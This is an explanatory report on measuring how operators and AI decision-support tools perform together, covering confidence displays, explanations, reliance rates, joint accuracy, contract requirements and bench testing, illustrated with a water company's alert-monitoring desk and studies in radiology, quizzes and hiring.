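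Jourdan tested a simpler confidence display on 74 licensed pilots. Each watched three recorded scenes from a flight simulator and counted the other aircraft. A tool drew a box around each aircraft it detected. In one scene it was right, in another it boxed an aircraft that wasn't there, and in the third it missed a real one. All the boxes looked the same to 39 of the pilots, while the other 35 saw paler boxes when the tool was less confident. Pilots rated their mental workload on a seven-point scale.

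| Tool's output | Correct counts, plain boxes | Correct counts, shaded boxes | Workload, plain boxes | Workload, shaded boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 87% | 91% | 4.15 | 4.45 |
| False detection | 8% | 66% | 4.17 | 5.21 |
| Missed aircraft | 8% | 11% | 4.18 | 4.49 |

Shading made a large difference with false detections, the only case in which it significantly raised workload. It barely helped with missed aircraft, because the tool draws no box around an aircraft it has not detected, so there is nothing to shade. The pilots averaged 2,300 flight hours, yet nearly all of them repeated the tool's mistake when the boxes were plain. They watched video and did not have to fly an aircraft at the same time, so the extra workload might be a bigger problem in a real cockpit.

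*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) found that when expert quiz players and an AI system disagreed, choosing the answer by the system's stated confidence was little better than guessing. In one example, a system gave the wrong element, carbon, with 93% confidence, while another gave the right one, nitrogen, with 87%.

Two differences might explain the conflict. First, confidence can only warn an operator if it falls when the tool is wrong, as it apparently did for the false aircraft but not for many quiz answers. A buyer can check this in a bench test by comparing the tool's confidence on its correct and incorrect outputs. Second, the operator must be able to act on the warning. The pilot could look again at the patch of sky marked by a pale box and check whether an aircraft was there, but the radiologist had only a middling probability for the whole X-ray, which didn't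 show where to look again.

### Explanations

The shaded boxes that Jourdan calls an explanation show only how sure the tool was. An explanation in the usual sense gives reasons for the score. It helps if it leads the operator to discover that the tool is wrong, but it can also make wrong advice more convincing or take time to read without changing the decision.

In another experiment in Jourdan's dissertation, radiologists outlined 690 brain tumours on MRI scans using a good or a poor tool, with or without explanations. They learned from the tool's correct outlines but also picked up its errors. Explanations improved their learning and protected them from the errors, and some radiologists learned from the poor tool's mistakes.

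The quiz results are more mixed. Explanations that cited specific clues from the question helped players abandon wrong answers 12% more often, but players were not good judges of explanations in general. Coherent reasoning and a correct understanding of the question indicated that an AI's answer was right, whereas players tended to trust explanations that contained quotations or resembled the question's wording. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues had people think aloud while using a language model to answer factual questions, and found that inconsistencies in its explanations also affected how far people relied on it.

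The effort needed to check an explanation probably accounts for much of this disagreement. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) cites a Stanford analysis which found that explanations reduce over-reliance only when using them is easier than doing the task without help and the person has a reason to scrutinise the output. A quiz player can compare a cited clue with the question in seconds, and a radiologist can compare an outline with the scan. If the panel at the monitoring desk shows that inlet pressure fell by 30% in ten minutes, the operator can look at the gauge. A list of 15 numerical weights takes time to read and gives the operator nothing to check it against.

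Time pressure also affects whether an explanation helps, so one that improves decisions in a user test with no queue might make them worse at a busy desk.

### Asking for a decision before giving advice

An operator who sees the advice first may never form an independent opinion. In 2021 Buçinca and colleagues tested interfaces meant to prevent this, for example by asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the recommendation and an explanation straight away. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so a satisfaction survey might lead a buyer to reject them.

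Later work suggests that deciding first can also cause errors, because people take an AI's agreement as proof that they were right. In Gor and colleagues' tournaments, 23 experienced players in teams agreed on an answer, saw the answers, confidence scores and explanations of two AI systems, and then gave a final answer. The teams with AI did better than either people or AI alone. They switched from a right answer to a wrong suggestion in only 1.7% of opportunities, and missed a correct suggestion in 3.9%. But when one of the AI systems agreed with a team's wrong first answer, the rate of missed correct suggestions rose to 64.5%.

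Every team decided before seeing the advice, so we cannot tell from the tournaments whether seeing the advice first would have been worse. Agarwal and colleagues included a version in which 35 radiologists assessed 50 patients without AI and then assessed them again with it. The study's main findings held across its designs, so making an unaided judgement first does not seem to be enough to make radiologists combine the evidence correctly.

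Deciding first also takes time. If it adds 30 seconds to each alert at the monitoring desk, the average time to a decision rises from 30 to 66 minutes, as it did with the slower panel. If the tool asks for a first decision on only one alert in five, the average rises to about 34 minutes. The company would also get a regular sample of what its operators decide without advice, which it needs to measure over-reliance properly.

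In Spatola's research, people came to rely more over time on assistance that gave direct answers than on assistance that supported their own deliberation. When the system later gave incorrect guidance, they were less able to detect even obvious errors. The article gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear. A one-afternoon test would probably miss it, and would record the direct answers as a gain in speed.

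### Advice for the cases people find hard

Advice has value only where it changes a decision, and McLaughlin and Spiess build their theory on this. It makes no difference if the operator ignores it or would have made the same decision anyway. To predict how much a tool will help, a designer therefore needs to know what the operator would decide alone and when the operator will follow the advice. The tool's benefit is the gain from decisions it corrects minus the loss from good decisions it spoils.

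In a test of this idea, 1,083 people each made 25 hiring decisions in an online game. Participants knew which role an applicant wanted, while the algorithm used only the applicant's personality type. All the applicants for engineering were good, as were 60% of those for sales and 40% of those for communications. Either the role or the personality type alone was enough to get 76% of decisions right.

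The predictive version of the algorithm gave the recommendation most likely to be correct across all applicants. The tuned version gave the best recommendation for sales and communications applicants, ignoring engineers because participants already knew to hire them. The two versions differed only on personality type E. The predictive version recommended hiring type E applicants because at least half of them were good. The tuned version recommended against hiring them because most of those outside engineering were bad. Two other versions gave no recommendation for some personality types.

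| Advice | Correct decisions | Decisions against the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | – |
| Predictive | 76.2% | 19.7% |
| Predictive, sometimes withheld | 78.8% | 23.5% |
| Tuned to uncertain cases | 81.6% | 25.6% |
| Tuned, sometimes withheld | 80.1% | 28.2% |

The best version was no more accurate by itself than the predictive one, since it gave wrong advice about type E engineers. It worked because participants overrode that advice. Neither a bench test nor a count of how often people followed its advice would have ranked it first.

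The version that performed best gave a recommendation on every applicant, although Forbes India describes it as offering selective recommendations. Once the advice was tuned, withholding some of it brought no further gain, and the difference between the two tuned versions could be due to chance. In theory, the version that sometimes withheld advice should have performed best, and McLaughlin and Spiess suspect that it was too complicated for people to use well.

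The game made selective compliance unusually easy because the screen displayed the algorithm's rules and reminded participants at each decision that the algorithm had no information about the role, which they knew. At the monitoring desk, the company would first have to find out which alerts its operators already judge well. If it gets this wrong, it will tune the tool for alerts that operators can handle alone, and the tool will give worse advice where they need help.

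### Accepting and overriding

When overriding the advice takes longer than accepting it, a busy operator has a motive to accept it just to save time, whatever the condition of the pump. The extra steps also distort the company's records, because a low override rate may mean either that the tool is good or that overriding is tedious.

Even without such a barrier, override rates are hard to interpret. Radiologists rejected 30% of the lung-clot tool's positive results in its first year and 12% in its second, after which the rate levelled off. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have learned that the tool was usually right, or may have stopped checking. They cannot separate the two explanations because their data contain the radiologists' diagnoses but no independent answer for each scan.

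The average also doesn't describe a typical radiologist, because some rejected half of the positive results and others accepted nearly all of them. The researchers also recorded how often each radiologist moved the pointer over an alert to look more closely. Those who did so for about 26% of alerts agreed with 91% of positive results. Agreement was only 81% both among those who rarely looked (8% of alerts) and among those who often looked (45%). The researchers suggest that those who rarely looked were bypassing the tool, while those who often looked were actively checking it. A monitoring report that contained only agreement rates would not distinguish these two groups.

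Some interfaces have a stronger control that switches the tool off. In the quiz tournaments, teams could mute an AI teammate to stop it from answering certain questions on its own. Muting raised the scores of eight of the nine teams, and these eight gained 79% of the points that perfect muting could have added. But 73% of muting decisions came too late, after the AI had already had the chance to lose points. People need to see several errors before they act, and in a control room each of those errors may be a missed fault.

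Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* argues that keeping people vigilant becomes more expensive as AI errors become rarer. If a tool is wrong on one alert in 10, an operator who handles 10 alerts an hour sees an error about once an hour. If it is wrong on one in 1,000, the operator sees an error about once every 12 eight-hour shifts and gets little practice in recognising them. The article recommends tools whose weak points people can predict, so that they know which outputs to check.

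### Feedback

At the monitoring desk, the operator gets a report on an alert only after sending a crew. If the operator closes the alert instead, no report comes back unless the pump fails badly enough for someone to notice. If an operator handles 80 alerts in a shift and sends crews to 20, the operator can learn whether those 20 were false alarms, but learns almost nothing about the 60 closed alerts, where any missed faults would be.

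The company could send crews to a few closed alerts chosen at random. Some crews would travel for nothing, but without these checks neither the operator nor the company can know how many faults they miss.

Practice with feedback seems to help. In the quiz tournaments, where players kept seeing how well their AI teammates performed, the teams' share of wrong answers fell from 28% to 18% over successive rounds. But help from a tool does not necessarily build skill. In an experiment reported by MIT Media Lab, an AI chatbot raised people's accuracy by about 21 percentage points while they were using it, but their unaided judgements did not improve over time. An operator in that position will be no better prepared when the tool is wrong or unavailable.

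### Handling time with and without a tool

Whether a tool saves time, as suppliers often promise, depends largely on which part of the job it takes over. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, the AI supplied only probabilities. Radiologists spent an average of 2.79 minutes per patient across all conditions, and AI predictions added about 4%, or roughly 7 seconds. The radiologists entered their assessments with sliders, so there was no report for the AI to write, and its predictions gave them more to read without removing any work.

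Two recent studies tested tools that write part of a radiology report. *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025) compared a bare list of suspected abnormalities with a full written analysis and a prefilled report. *NV-Reason-CT* (2026) gave radiologists a draft CT report that they could copy and edit.

| Study | What the tool supplied | Time without it | Time with it |
|---|---|---|---|
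| Agarwal and colleagues | Probabilities | About 2.8 minutes | About 4% longer |
| *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* | List of abnormalities | – | Almost no saving |
| *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* | Written analysis and prefilled report, abnormal cases | About 5.5 minutes | About 2.5 minutes |
| *NV-Reason-CT* | Draft report | 26.25 minutes | 13.13 minutes |

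The bare list saved almost no time because a radiologist who reads "pneumothorax" (a collapsed lung) still has to find it on the image and describe it. The CT radiologists said they had not missed any findings in their own review, so the time they saved was presumably mostly in writing.

The radiologists reported the CT times themselves, and people can overestimate how much time AI saves them. A draft report creates the same risk as Khoobi's prefilled form. The radiologists rated their confidence in their decisions favourably, but a survey cannot detect errors they overlooked. *From Bench to Bedside* (2025) offers some reassurance about report quality. For each patient, one junior radiologist edited an AI draft while another wrote a report without help. At least three of the expert judges preferred the AI-assisted report in 52.7% of cases, and the assisted group was faster on complex cases.

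Faster reading by one radiologist does not always shorten the patient's wait. At the health system with the lung-clot tool, the average time from order to diagnosis stayed at 3.6 hours while the number of scans rose by 16%. The researchers interpret this as higher productivity because each radiologist's monthly volume of these scans rose from 5.3 to 10.4. If both figures cover the same period, about 40% fewer radiologists were reading these scans in a typical month. Those who remained may have become faster through practice, with or without AI. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis in which AI cut reading time by 27%, and a hospital study in which neither reporting nor patient turnaround was faster nine months after the introduction of a similar tool.

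A small increase in handling time matters more when the operator is busy. Suppose a tool makes each alert at the monitoring desk take 4% longer to handle, or 5.2 minutes instead of 5. With 10 alerts an hour, the average time to a decision rises from 30 to 39 minutes. With six alerts an hour, it rises from 10 to just under 11. The slower tool would therefore seem acceptable in a test at a quiet desk.

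### How accurate help can add mental effort

Even a tool that makes no errors can increase the mental effort people spend on a decision. Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt (2024), in *Human and Machine*, explain this with a mathematical model. A person has to choose between two answers, such as "fault" and "no fault", and starts with an estimate of how likely each one is. Examining the case provides more information but takes mental effort, especially when the person is short of time or doing several things at once. The machine accurately checks part of the case without any mental effort from the person, who then decides how closely to examine the rest.

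In this model, it is rational not to examine a case if the answer already seems obvious enough. Let a correct decision be worth 1, and let λ be the effort that attention takes, measured on the same scale. The formulas that Boyacı and colleagues derive imply that examining a case for a possible fault is worthwhile only if the probability of a fault is above 1 ÷ (1 + e^(1/λ)). This threshold is 0.7% for a low λ of 0.2 and 12% for a high λ of 0.5.

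Suppose 10% of cases are real faults. An operator with plenty of time, whose limit is 0.7%, examines every case. An operator under pressure, whose limit is 12%, examines none of them and always answers "no fault", which is right 90% of the time.

A machine that rules out half of all cases with certainty doubles the probability of a fault among the remaining cases to 20%. The unhurried operator can skip the cases the machine has ruled out, and uses about a fifth less effort overall. For the operator under pressure, 20% is above the limit of 12%, so the remaining half of the cases are now worth examining. That operator's effort rises from zero, and correct decisions rise from 90% to 94%. The operator also starts sending crews to working pumps by mistake, in about 0.6% of cases.

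The extra effort is worthwhile in the model because accuracy improves. The pilots with shaded boxes loosely fit this pattern. A pale box gave them a reason to look again, and their workload rose when there was a false box to find. But their results don't test the model, because the comparison group also had a tool.

The model covers one decision at a time and has no queue. At a real desk, examining more cases takes longer, so the backlog grows. That puts the operator under more pressure and again makes attention harder to spare. If it becomes hard enough to spare, the operator will go back to closing alerts without examining them, including those the tool correctly flagged.

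## Setting requirements for the operator and the tool together

An operator who closes alerts without examining them makes the same decisions whether the tool is right 80% of the time or 99%. If the water company's contract sets a minimum only for the tool's accuracy, the supplier can meet it without improving any decisions. The company also needs requirements for the decisions operators make with the tool and the time they take.

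A more accurate tool can produce a worse joint result. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) models an operator who accepts confident advice and works out the uncertain cases unaided, which takes effort. Under this assumption, the tool's accuracy matters only on the cases where it is confident. On one artificial dataset, training a simple model to maximise a joint score that counts both mistakes and effort lowered the model's accuracy from 86% to 69% but raised the score from 0.59 to 0.65, where 1 is a correct decision with no effort.

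However, the payoff measured on test cases fell on all four real datasets, and no people took part in the experiments. The paper shows that the most accurate tool is not always the best one to work with, but it gives buyers no reason to ask for a less accurate one.

*Position* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) proposes a long list of measures for people working with AI, including task performance, time, mental effort and appropriate reliance. Those four are enough for most requirements. The organisation pays for good decisions and short handling times, which the first two measure. Measuring mental effort and reliance helps to explain a bad result, and can give early warning of one that a short test would miss.

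### Reliance rates

The over-reliance rate is the share of the tool's wrong advice that operators follow. The under-reliance rate is the share of its correct advice that they reject. Suppose the tool at the monitoring desk advises either "send a crew" or "close the alert", and testers know the correct answer in 100 cases.

| | Operator follows | Operator rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool right | 64 | 16 | 80 |
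| Tool wrong | 12 | 8 | 20 |

The under-reliance rate is 16 ÷ 80, or 20%, and the over-reliance rate is 12 ÷ 20, or 60%. Operators decided correctly when they followed right advice (64 cases) or rejected wrong advice (8 cases). Joint accuracy is therefore 72%, which is worse than the 80% the company would get by following the tool every time. Operators overrode the tool 24 times and were right in only 8. When a decision has only two options, operators can beat the tool only if more than half of their overrides are right.

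If a is the tool's accuracy, u the under-reliance rate and o the over-reliance rate, then:

joint accuracy = a × (1 − u) + (1 − a) × (1 − o)

With three or more options the result would be lower, because an operator can reject wrong advice and then choose another wrong answer.

A more accurate model may improve joint accuracy only a little. If the supplier raises the tool's accuracy from 80% to 95% and the reliance rates stay the same, joint accuracy rises only from 72% to 78%. If a clearer display instead cuts under-reliance from 20% to 5%, joint accuracy rises to 84% with the old model. The reliance rates would probably change as operators got used to a better tool, so the company would have to measure them again.

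The agreement rate is a poor substitute. These operators agreed with the tool in 76 of 100 cases. Another group could also agree in 76 cases but be correct in 96, by rejecting all 20 pieces of wrong advice and only 4 pieces of right advice. Raees and Papangelis found agreement rates in eight of the 22 papers they reviewed, and note that these rates do not show whether the reliance was appropriate.

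A contract also has to specify the denominator for any error rate, because a supplier could truthfully report the same 12 mistakes as 60% of the wrong advice, 16% of the advice that operators followed or 12% of all cases.

The requirement should also say whether over-reliance includes mistakes that operators would have made without the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) does not count them.

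Suppose the operators at the desk had recorded a first decision in all 100 cases:

| | First decision right | First decision wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tool right (80 cases) | 56, all kept | 24, of which operators corrected 8 |
| Tool wrong (20 cases) | 13, of which operators kept 8 | 7, all kept |

The final decisions are the same as before. But operators switched from a right answer to a wrong one in only 5 of 13 possible cases, so the over-reliance rate is 38% under the stricter definition instead of 60%. If the contract set a limit of 50%, the tool would fail under one definition and pass under the other.

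Researchers who use the stricter approach usually report two rates. Relative self-reliance is the share of right first decisions that people keep against wrong advice, here 8 of 13, or 62%. Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first decisions that people correct after right advice, here 8 of 24, or 33%. The second rate is more worrying for the water company, because operators ignored two thirds of the advice that could have helped them.

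### Combining errors and delay

A tool that reduces errors but takes longer to use may or may not be worthwhile. To decide, the buyer can express both effects in minutes:

loss per case = error rate × cost of a wrong decision + handling time

Suppose a tool reduces errors from 10% to 8% of cases, and a wrong decision is as bad as losing 60 minutes of work. The gain is 0.02 × 60, or 1.2 minutes per case. If the tool adds 1.5 minutes of handling time, the company loses an average of 0.3 minutes per case. It would break even if a wrong decision were as bad as losing 75 minutes, or if the supplier cut the added handling time to 1.2 minutes.

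Before the test, the company should decide how many minutes of lost time to count for each wrong decision. Once the results are in, people can argue for whichever figure supports their view of the tool, such as 90 minutes if they want it or 45 if they don't.

Assigning the same loss to every error can also hide a change in the kind of error. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, suggest composite measures that include the expected loss from each kind. For example, a missed fault might lose 240 minutes and a needless crew visit 15.

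| Per 100 alerts | Missed faults | Needless visits | Error rate | Cost of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 2 | 8 | 10% | 600 minutes |
| With the tool | 3 | 5 | 8% | 795 minutes |

As before, the average error without the tool wastes 60 minutes, and the error rate falls from 10% to 8% with the tool. But the time lost to errors rises by almost 2 minutes per alert, not counting any extra reading time.

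The formula also assumes that operators have time to spare. At 10 alerts an hour, increasing the usual time per alert from 5 minutes to 6.5 would make the backlog grow without limit. Even at six alerts an hour, the average time from alert to decision would rise from 10 minutes to almost 19. If a late decision does harm, the company should add a cost for each minute of waiting or set a separate limit on the wait.

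### Thresholds and conditions

Buyers often ask for a tool that performs "as well as a human". The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) advises against such comparisons because they are ambiguous. They leave open whether the tool has to match the best person or the average one, and whether it has to match that person's peak or usual performance. A number with stated conditions avoids the argument. The water company might set these thresholds, which are only illustrative:

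| Measure | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Decision quality | At least 90% of decisions correct, and no more than 5% of real faults missed |
| Handling time | Average of 5 minutes or less per alert, and 30 minutes or less from alert to decision |
| Reliance | Over-reliance of 30% or less, and under-reliance of 5% or less |
| Workload | Average rating of 5 or less on a seven-point scale of mental effort |

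If the tool is right on 80% of alerts, operators who only just meet both reliance limits decide correctly 90% of the time, so the first and third rows are consistent. The workload limit allows an increase up to a ceiling, because accurate advice can give operators a good reason to look harder.

The thresholds apply at 10 alerts an hour for a full eight-hour shift, with operators from the normal roster who have had the standard training, and with the version of the tool that will enter service. The contract should also state what share of the test cases are real faults and in what share the tool is wrong. Otherwise, a supplier can raise joint accuracy by choosing easier cases. Each threshold also needs a pass rule that allows for chance variation, which depends on how many operators and cases the test includes.

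### Comparing with the operator alone and the tool alone

A joint accuracy of 72% can be good or bad, depending on the comparison. In the example, operators were right in 69% of their first decisions and the tool was right in 80% of cases, so the combination was more accurate than the operators' first decisions but less accurate than the tool alone.

Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, turn this into a test. Let T be the outcome of a case when the operator uses the tool, Y_H the outcome with the operator alone, and Y_A the outcome with the tool alone. The average gains over the two alternatives are:

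Δ_H = E[T − Y_H]

Δ_A = E[T − Y_A]

E is the average over all cases. The organisation keeps the combination only if Δ_H > δ_H and Δ_A > δ_A, where each δ is the smallest improvement it considers worthwhile. At the monitoring desk, Δ_H is +0.03 and Δ_A is −0.08, so the combination fails even if both minimums are zero. The outcome can also include the combined loss, which makes the second comparison harder to pass because a tool working alone uses no operator time.

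Vaccaro and colleagues had already found this pattern in an analysis of 106 older experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.23. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people alone were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI alone was better.

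In one of the studies, people did two tasks with an AI that was right 73% of the time on each. They spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to follow its advice every time. They classified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either achieved alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the advice.

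The pattern has persisted with newer systems. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined results from 420 papers on generative AI. On average, people working with AI scored 0.53 higher than people alone, but 0.35 lower than the better of the two working alone. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included the AI working alone, so most of this research cannot be used for the second comparison. Results were better when people and AI did different parts of the task, although the researchers caution that other features of those experiments may explain this. The results also varied so widely that neither average predicts how a particular tool will do.

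Khosravi and Huo applied their test to two studies in which clinicians assessed the same cases with and without AI. The chest X-ray data appear to come from the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average accuracy. The score is higher when the stated probability is closer to the outcome. If a condition is present, a clinician who rates it 70% likely gets 91 points out of 100, and one who says 60% gets 84. The table gives standard errors in brackets. Its last column, calculated from the two gains, shows what share of the gap between the unassisted clinician and the model was closed by the advice.

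| Setting | Gain over clinician alone | Gain over model alone | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray, first design, no patient history | +0.56 (0.26) | −1.75 (0.55) | 24% |
| X-ray, first design, with history | +0.24 (0.31) | −1.43 (0.63) | 14% |
| X-ray, second design, no history | +1.85 (0.73) | −2.46 (0.91) | 43% |
| X-ray, second design, with history | +1.06 (0.76) | −1.57 (0.73) | 40% |
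| Melanoma, AI advice | +8.36 (1.07) | −2.06 (1.08) | 80% |
| Melanoma, AI advice with explanations | +7.13 (1.07) | −3.28 (1.08) | 68% |

Assisted clinicians did better than unassisted ones but worse than the model in all six settings. Two of the gains over unassisted clinicians could be due to chance, both in settings where radiologists also saw the patient's history. A buyer who compared assisted clinicians only with unassisted ones would have called the melanoma tool a clear success and missed that clinicians were still losing some of the value of its advice.

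These were reader studies, not ordinary clinical work, and some clinicians saw the same case more than once. The score also does not account for time, and it gives a missed cancer the same weight as a false alarm of the same size. A hospital that considers missed cancers much worse than false alarms could reach a different conclusion from the same data.

Programming provides a counterexample, where people using an AI tool did better than people alone or the tool alone. Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *CentaurEval*, gave 45 students and recent graduates four programming tasks each, two with an AI coding agent and two without. The participants solved 28 of 90 tasks (31%) with the agent and 17 of 90 (19%) without it. The agent alone solved 0.67% of a larger set of similar tasks.

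However, the researchers kept a type of task only if their main model solved no more than 5% of its test versions and each of the other models no more than 10%, so the agent was bound to do badly alone. The models date from July 2025, and Luo and colleagues expect better agents to solve some of the tasks without help. A buyer should repeat the comparison with the tool alone whenever the supplier replaces the model.

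### Replaying selected cases

Once a tool is in service, the organisation sees only what operators decide with it. The organisation can replay past cases to estimate what operators would decide without the tool and what the tool would decide alone. For the first estimate, operators decide cases they have not seen before, without advice. At 5 minutes each, 3,000 replays would take 250 hours of staff time. The second estimate takes almost no extra work for a decision-support tool, because the log already contains its advice.

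Khosravi and Huo's method chooses which cases to replay within a fixed budget. Each case gets two probabilities of replay, one for each alternative. Each probability is higher when the outcome is hard to predict from what the organisation already knows, and when the comparison is close to its threshold. Other things being equal, a replay that costs four times as much gets half the probability.

The estimate then corrects for the cases that nobody replayed. Let m be the predicted outcome without the tool, and q the probability of replay. A case without a replay contributes T − m to the average gain. A replayed case contributes:

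T − m − (Y − m) ÷ q

Suppose an operator with the tool was right (T = 1), the predicted chance that an operator alone would be right is 0.7, and the chance of a replay, q, is 0.2. Without a replay, the case contributes 0.3. If a replay finds that the operator alone is wrong (Y = 0), it contributes 3.8, and if the operator alone is right (Y = 1), it contributes −1.2. The expected contribution equals the true gain in both situations. It is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 3.8 = 1 if the operator alone would have been wrong, and 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × (−1.2) = 0 if the operator alone would have been right. A poor prediction makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it.

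In simulations where one comparison was much harder to settle than the other, the method had a 77% chance of correctly showing that the combination beat both alternatives, compared with 65% for a standard method that ignores how close each comparison is to its threshold. When the two comparisons were about equally hard, the new method did worse than the standard one, at 39% against 44%.

The method also needs a pilot, which in the simulations had 500 cases, with all three outcomes for each. When the researchers reduced the main sample from 3,000 cases to 1,000, the method did no better than giving every case an equal chance of being replayed. A small organisation can therefore use a plain random sample. Either way, it needs the right answer for each case. The water company has no right answers for closed alerts unless it sends crews to check some of them.

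### When a person has to decide

Comparison with the tool alone seems pointless if the organisation is not allowed to let the tool decide. A benefits office that must have a caseworker decide each claim cannot use the model alone. If it required caseworkers using the tool to be more accurate than the model, it might reject a tool that raises their accuracy from 69% to 72%. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) accept that people alone can be the appropriate baseline where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation.

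This is a good reason not to make the second comparison a condition of acceptance, but the office should still measure it. The 8 percentage points between 72% and 80% are a potential benefit of the tool that the office does not get, and a better display or better training might recover some of it.

The comparison also tests whether human review improves on the model's decisions. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, argue that researchers should check whether methods for human oversight of AI do better than deferring to the model. If caseworkers do no better than the model alone, the office has little basis for telling claimants that human review protects them from the model's mistakes.

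Matching the tool's accuracy is also not a safe target by itself. Operators who accept all advice match it exactly, with an over-reliance rate of 100%, and a manager could reach the target by making overrides so tedious that nobody attempts one. The requirement therefore needs a limit on over-reliance as well as a minimum for joint accuracy.

The tool-alone figure can also make the tool look better than it is. If the test cases leave out facts that only the operator would know, or include none of the rare errors that do the most damage, the operator has nothing to contribute. Vaccaro and colleagues note that an organisation may want to keep people in the process for those rare errors even if the AI is cheaper and more accurate on average.

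A reasonable rule for the benefits office is that caseworkers with the tool must outperform caseworkers without it and stay within the over-reliance limit. The office also reports the gap between caseworkers with the tool and the tool alone. If that gap exceeds a stated size, say 5 percentage points, the supplier and the office must look for the cause.

The US military has a similar problem with weapons. Its policy requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and the Department of Defense guidebook says testers will need this requirement expressed as a testable hypothesis. For the monitoring desk, the hypothesis might be that operators handling 10 alerts an hour override wrong advice within 5 minutes at least 70% of the time, when the screen contains enough information to show that the advice is wrong.

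### What the contract can demand

A buyer needs data to check any of these requirements, and the supplier may control that data. The Department of Defense guidebook warns that measurements of how people and AI work together under high workload or stress have to be in the contract. It also advises programmes to contract for diagnostic data on how the tool reaches its outputs, because testers can't extend a good result to untested conditions until they know whether it came from good reasoning or luck.

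For the water company, the most important item is a log that it can export without the supplier's help. For each alert, the log should record:

- the version of the tool, the input data, and the advice and score as the operator saw them
- when the alert arrived, when the operator opened it and when the operator decided
- the operator's first decision, if the interface asks for one, and the final decision
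- any override and the reason for it
- the right answer, once someone finds out what it was

The first four items yield the handling time and the agreement rate. Adding the last one gives the reliance rates and the tool-alone baseline.

Testers also need to be able to hide the tool's advice on some cases, to measure how operators perform without it. They need to be able to add seeded cases, which have known answers, to find out how operators respond when the tool is wrong. If the supplier's software can do neither, adding these functions after the contract is signed may be expensive.

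Suppliers may regard training data and details of the model as trade secrets. The guidebook suggests asking for bids with different levels of access, so the buyer can compare the price of access with the cost of the extra testing needed without it. Records of how the model performed during development can also reduce the testing needed.

Responsibility for the joint result is harder to assign than responsibility for accuracy. The supplier controls the display, while the buyer controls staffing and training, so each can blame the other for a failure. The guidebook mentions that a contract may require the government to provide typical end users for tests. The water company could make the same commitment, in wording such as:

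*The buyer shall provide 12 operators from its normal roster who have completed the standard training. Working full shifts at 10 alerts an hour with the release version of the tool, they shall follow no more than 30% of the tool's wrong advice and reject no more than 5% of its right advice. The supplier shall give the buyer's testers the complete log and the means to hide advice and add test cases.*

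If operators fail to meet a threshold, the log helps locate the cause. If the tool was wrong more often than its bench test indicated, the problem is probably in the model. If alerts sat unopened, the cause is probably workload or the order of the queue. If operators opened correct alerts promptly but rejected them, the company should look at the score, the explanation and the training.

The same log measures individual operators, so managers could use override counts to rate staff. Operators would then have a reason to agree with the tool, and the reliance rates would no longer reflect their judgement. The company can prevent this by agreeing with staff beforehand that it will use the test records only to evaluate the tool.

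## Testing without operators: model scores and simulated users

Testing the water company's contract requirements takes 12 operators working full eight-hour shifts, or 96 hours of staff time for one version of the tool. Repeating that after every change to the model or the screen would be too expensive, so developers start with tests without operators. They run the tool on stored cases or have a language model act as the user. These tests are cheap and find many faults, but a tool can do well in both and still fail when operators use it.

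### What a bench test establishes

Suppose the water company runs its tool on 1,000 stored alerts, 50 of them from burst mains. The tool is right on 30 of the bursts and 920 of the other alerts. Its overall accuracy is 95%, but it is wrong about 40% of the bursts. A bench test should therefore give a separate error rate for each type of case. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a test of ChatGPT Health, a chatbot for the public, which recommended too little care in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could manage at home.

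Finding rare errors takes more cases than operators have time to review. If the tool misses 2% of real faults, a user test with 40 real faults has a 45% chance of including no misses. A bench test on 2,000 stored faults would produce about 40 misses, and testers could later use some of them as seeded cases to check whether operators notice them.

A bench test also measures response time. The company can send the tool ten alerts at once and time the last response. If the operator has to wait for that response, the delay adds to their handling time.

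Stability means that the output stays the same when nothing relevant has changed. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. In *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, Harada (2026) gave a commercial model Japanese symptom descriptions for 24 mild, 24 intermediate and 24 urgent cases, and asked it to choose one of ten actions, from watchful waiting to calling an ambulance. Reducing the randomness to almost zero made the answers more reproducible, but the model still recommended too little care for urgent cases, and repeating a test can't reveal an error the model makes every time.

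Testers can check some properties without knowing the right answers, which suits the water company because it doesn't know the right answer for most closed alerts. *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues, 2023) describes metamorphic testing, in which testers change an input in a way that should have a predictable effect. If a maintenance note reads "crew at the valve" instead of "valve crew on site", the score should stay the same. If the pressure falls faster and nothing else changes, the fault score should not go down.

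Combinatorial testing limits the number of conditions to try. If five settings, such as season and pump type, have four values each, there are 1,024 combinations, but 16 well-chosen tests cover every pair of values from two different settings.

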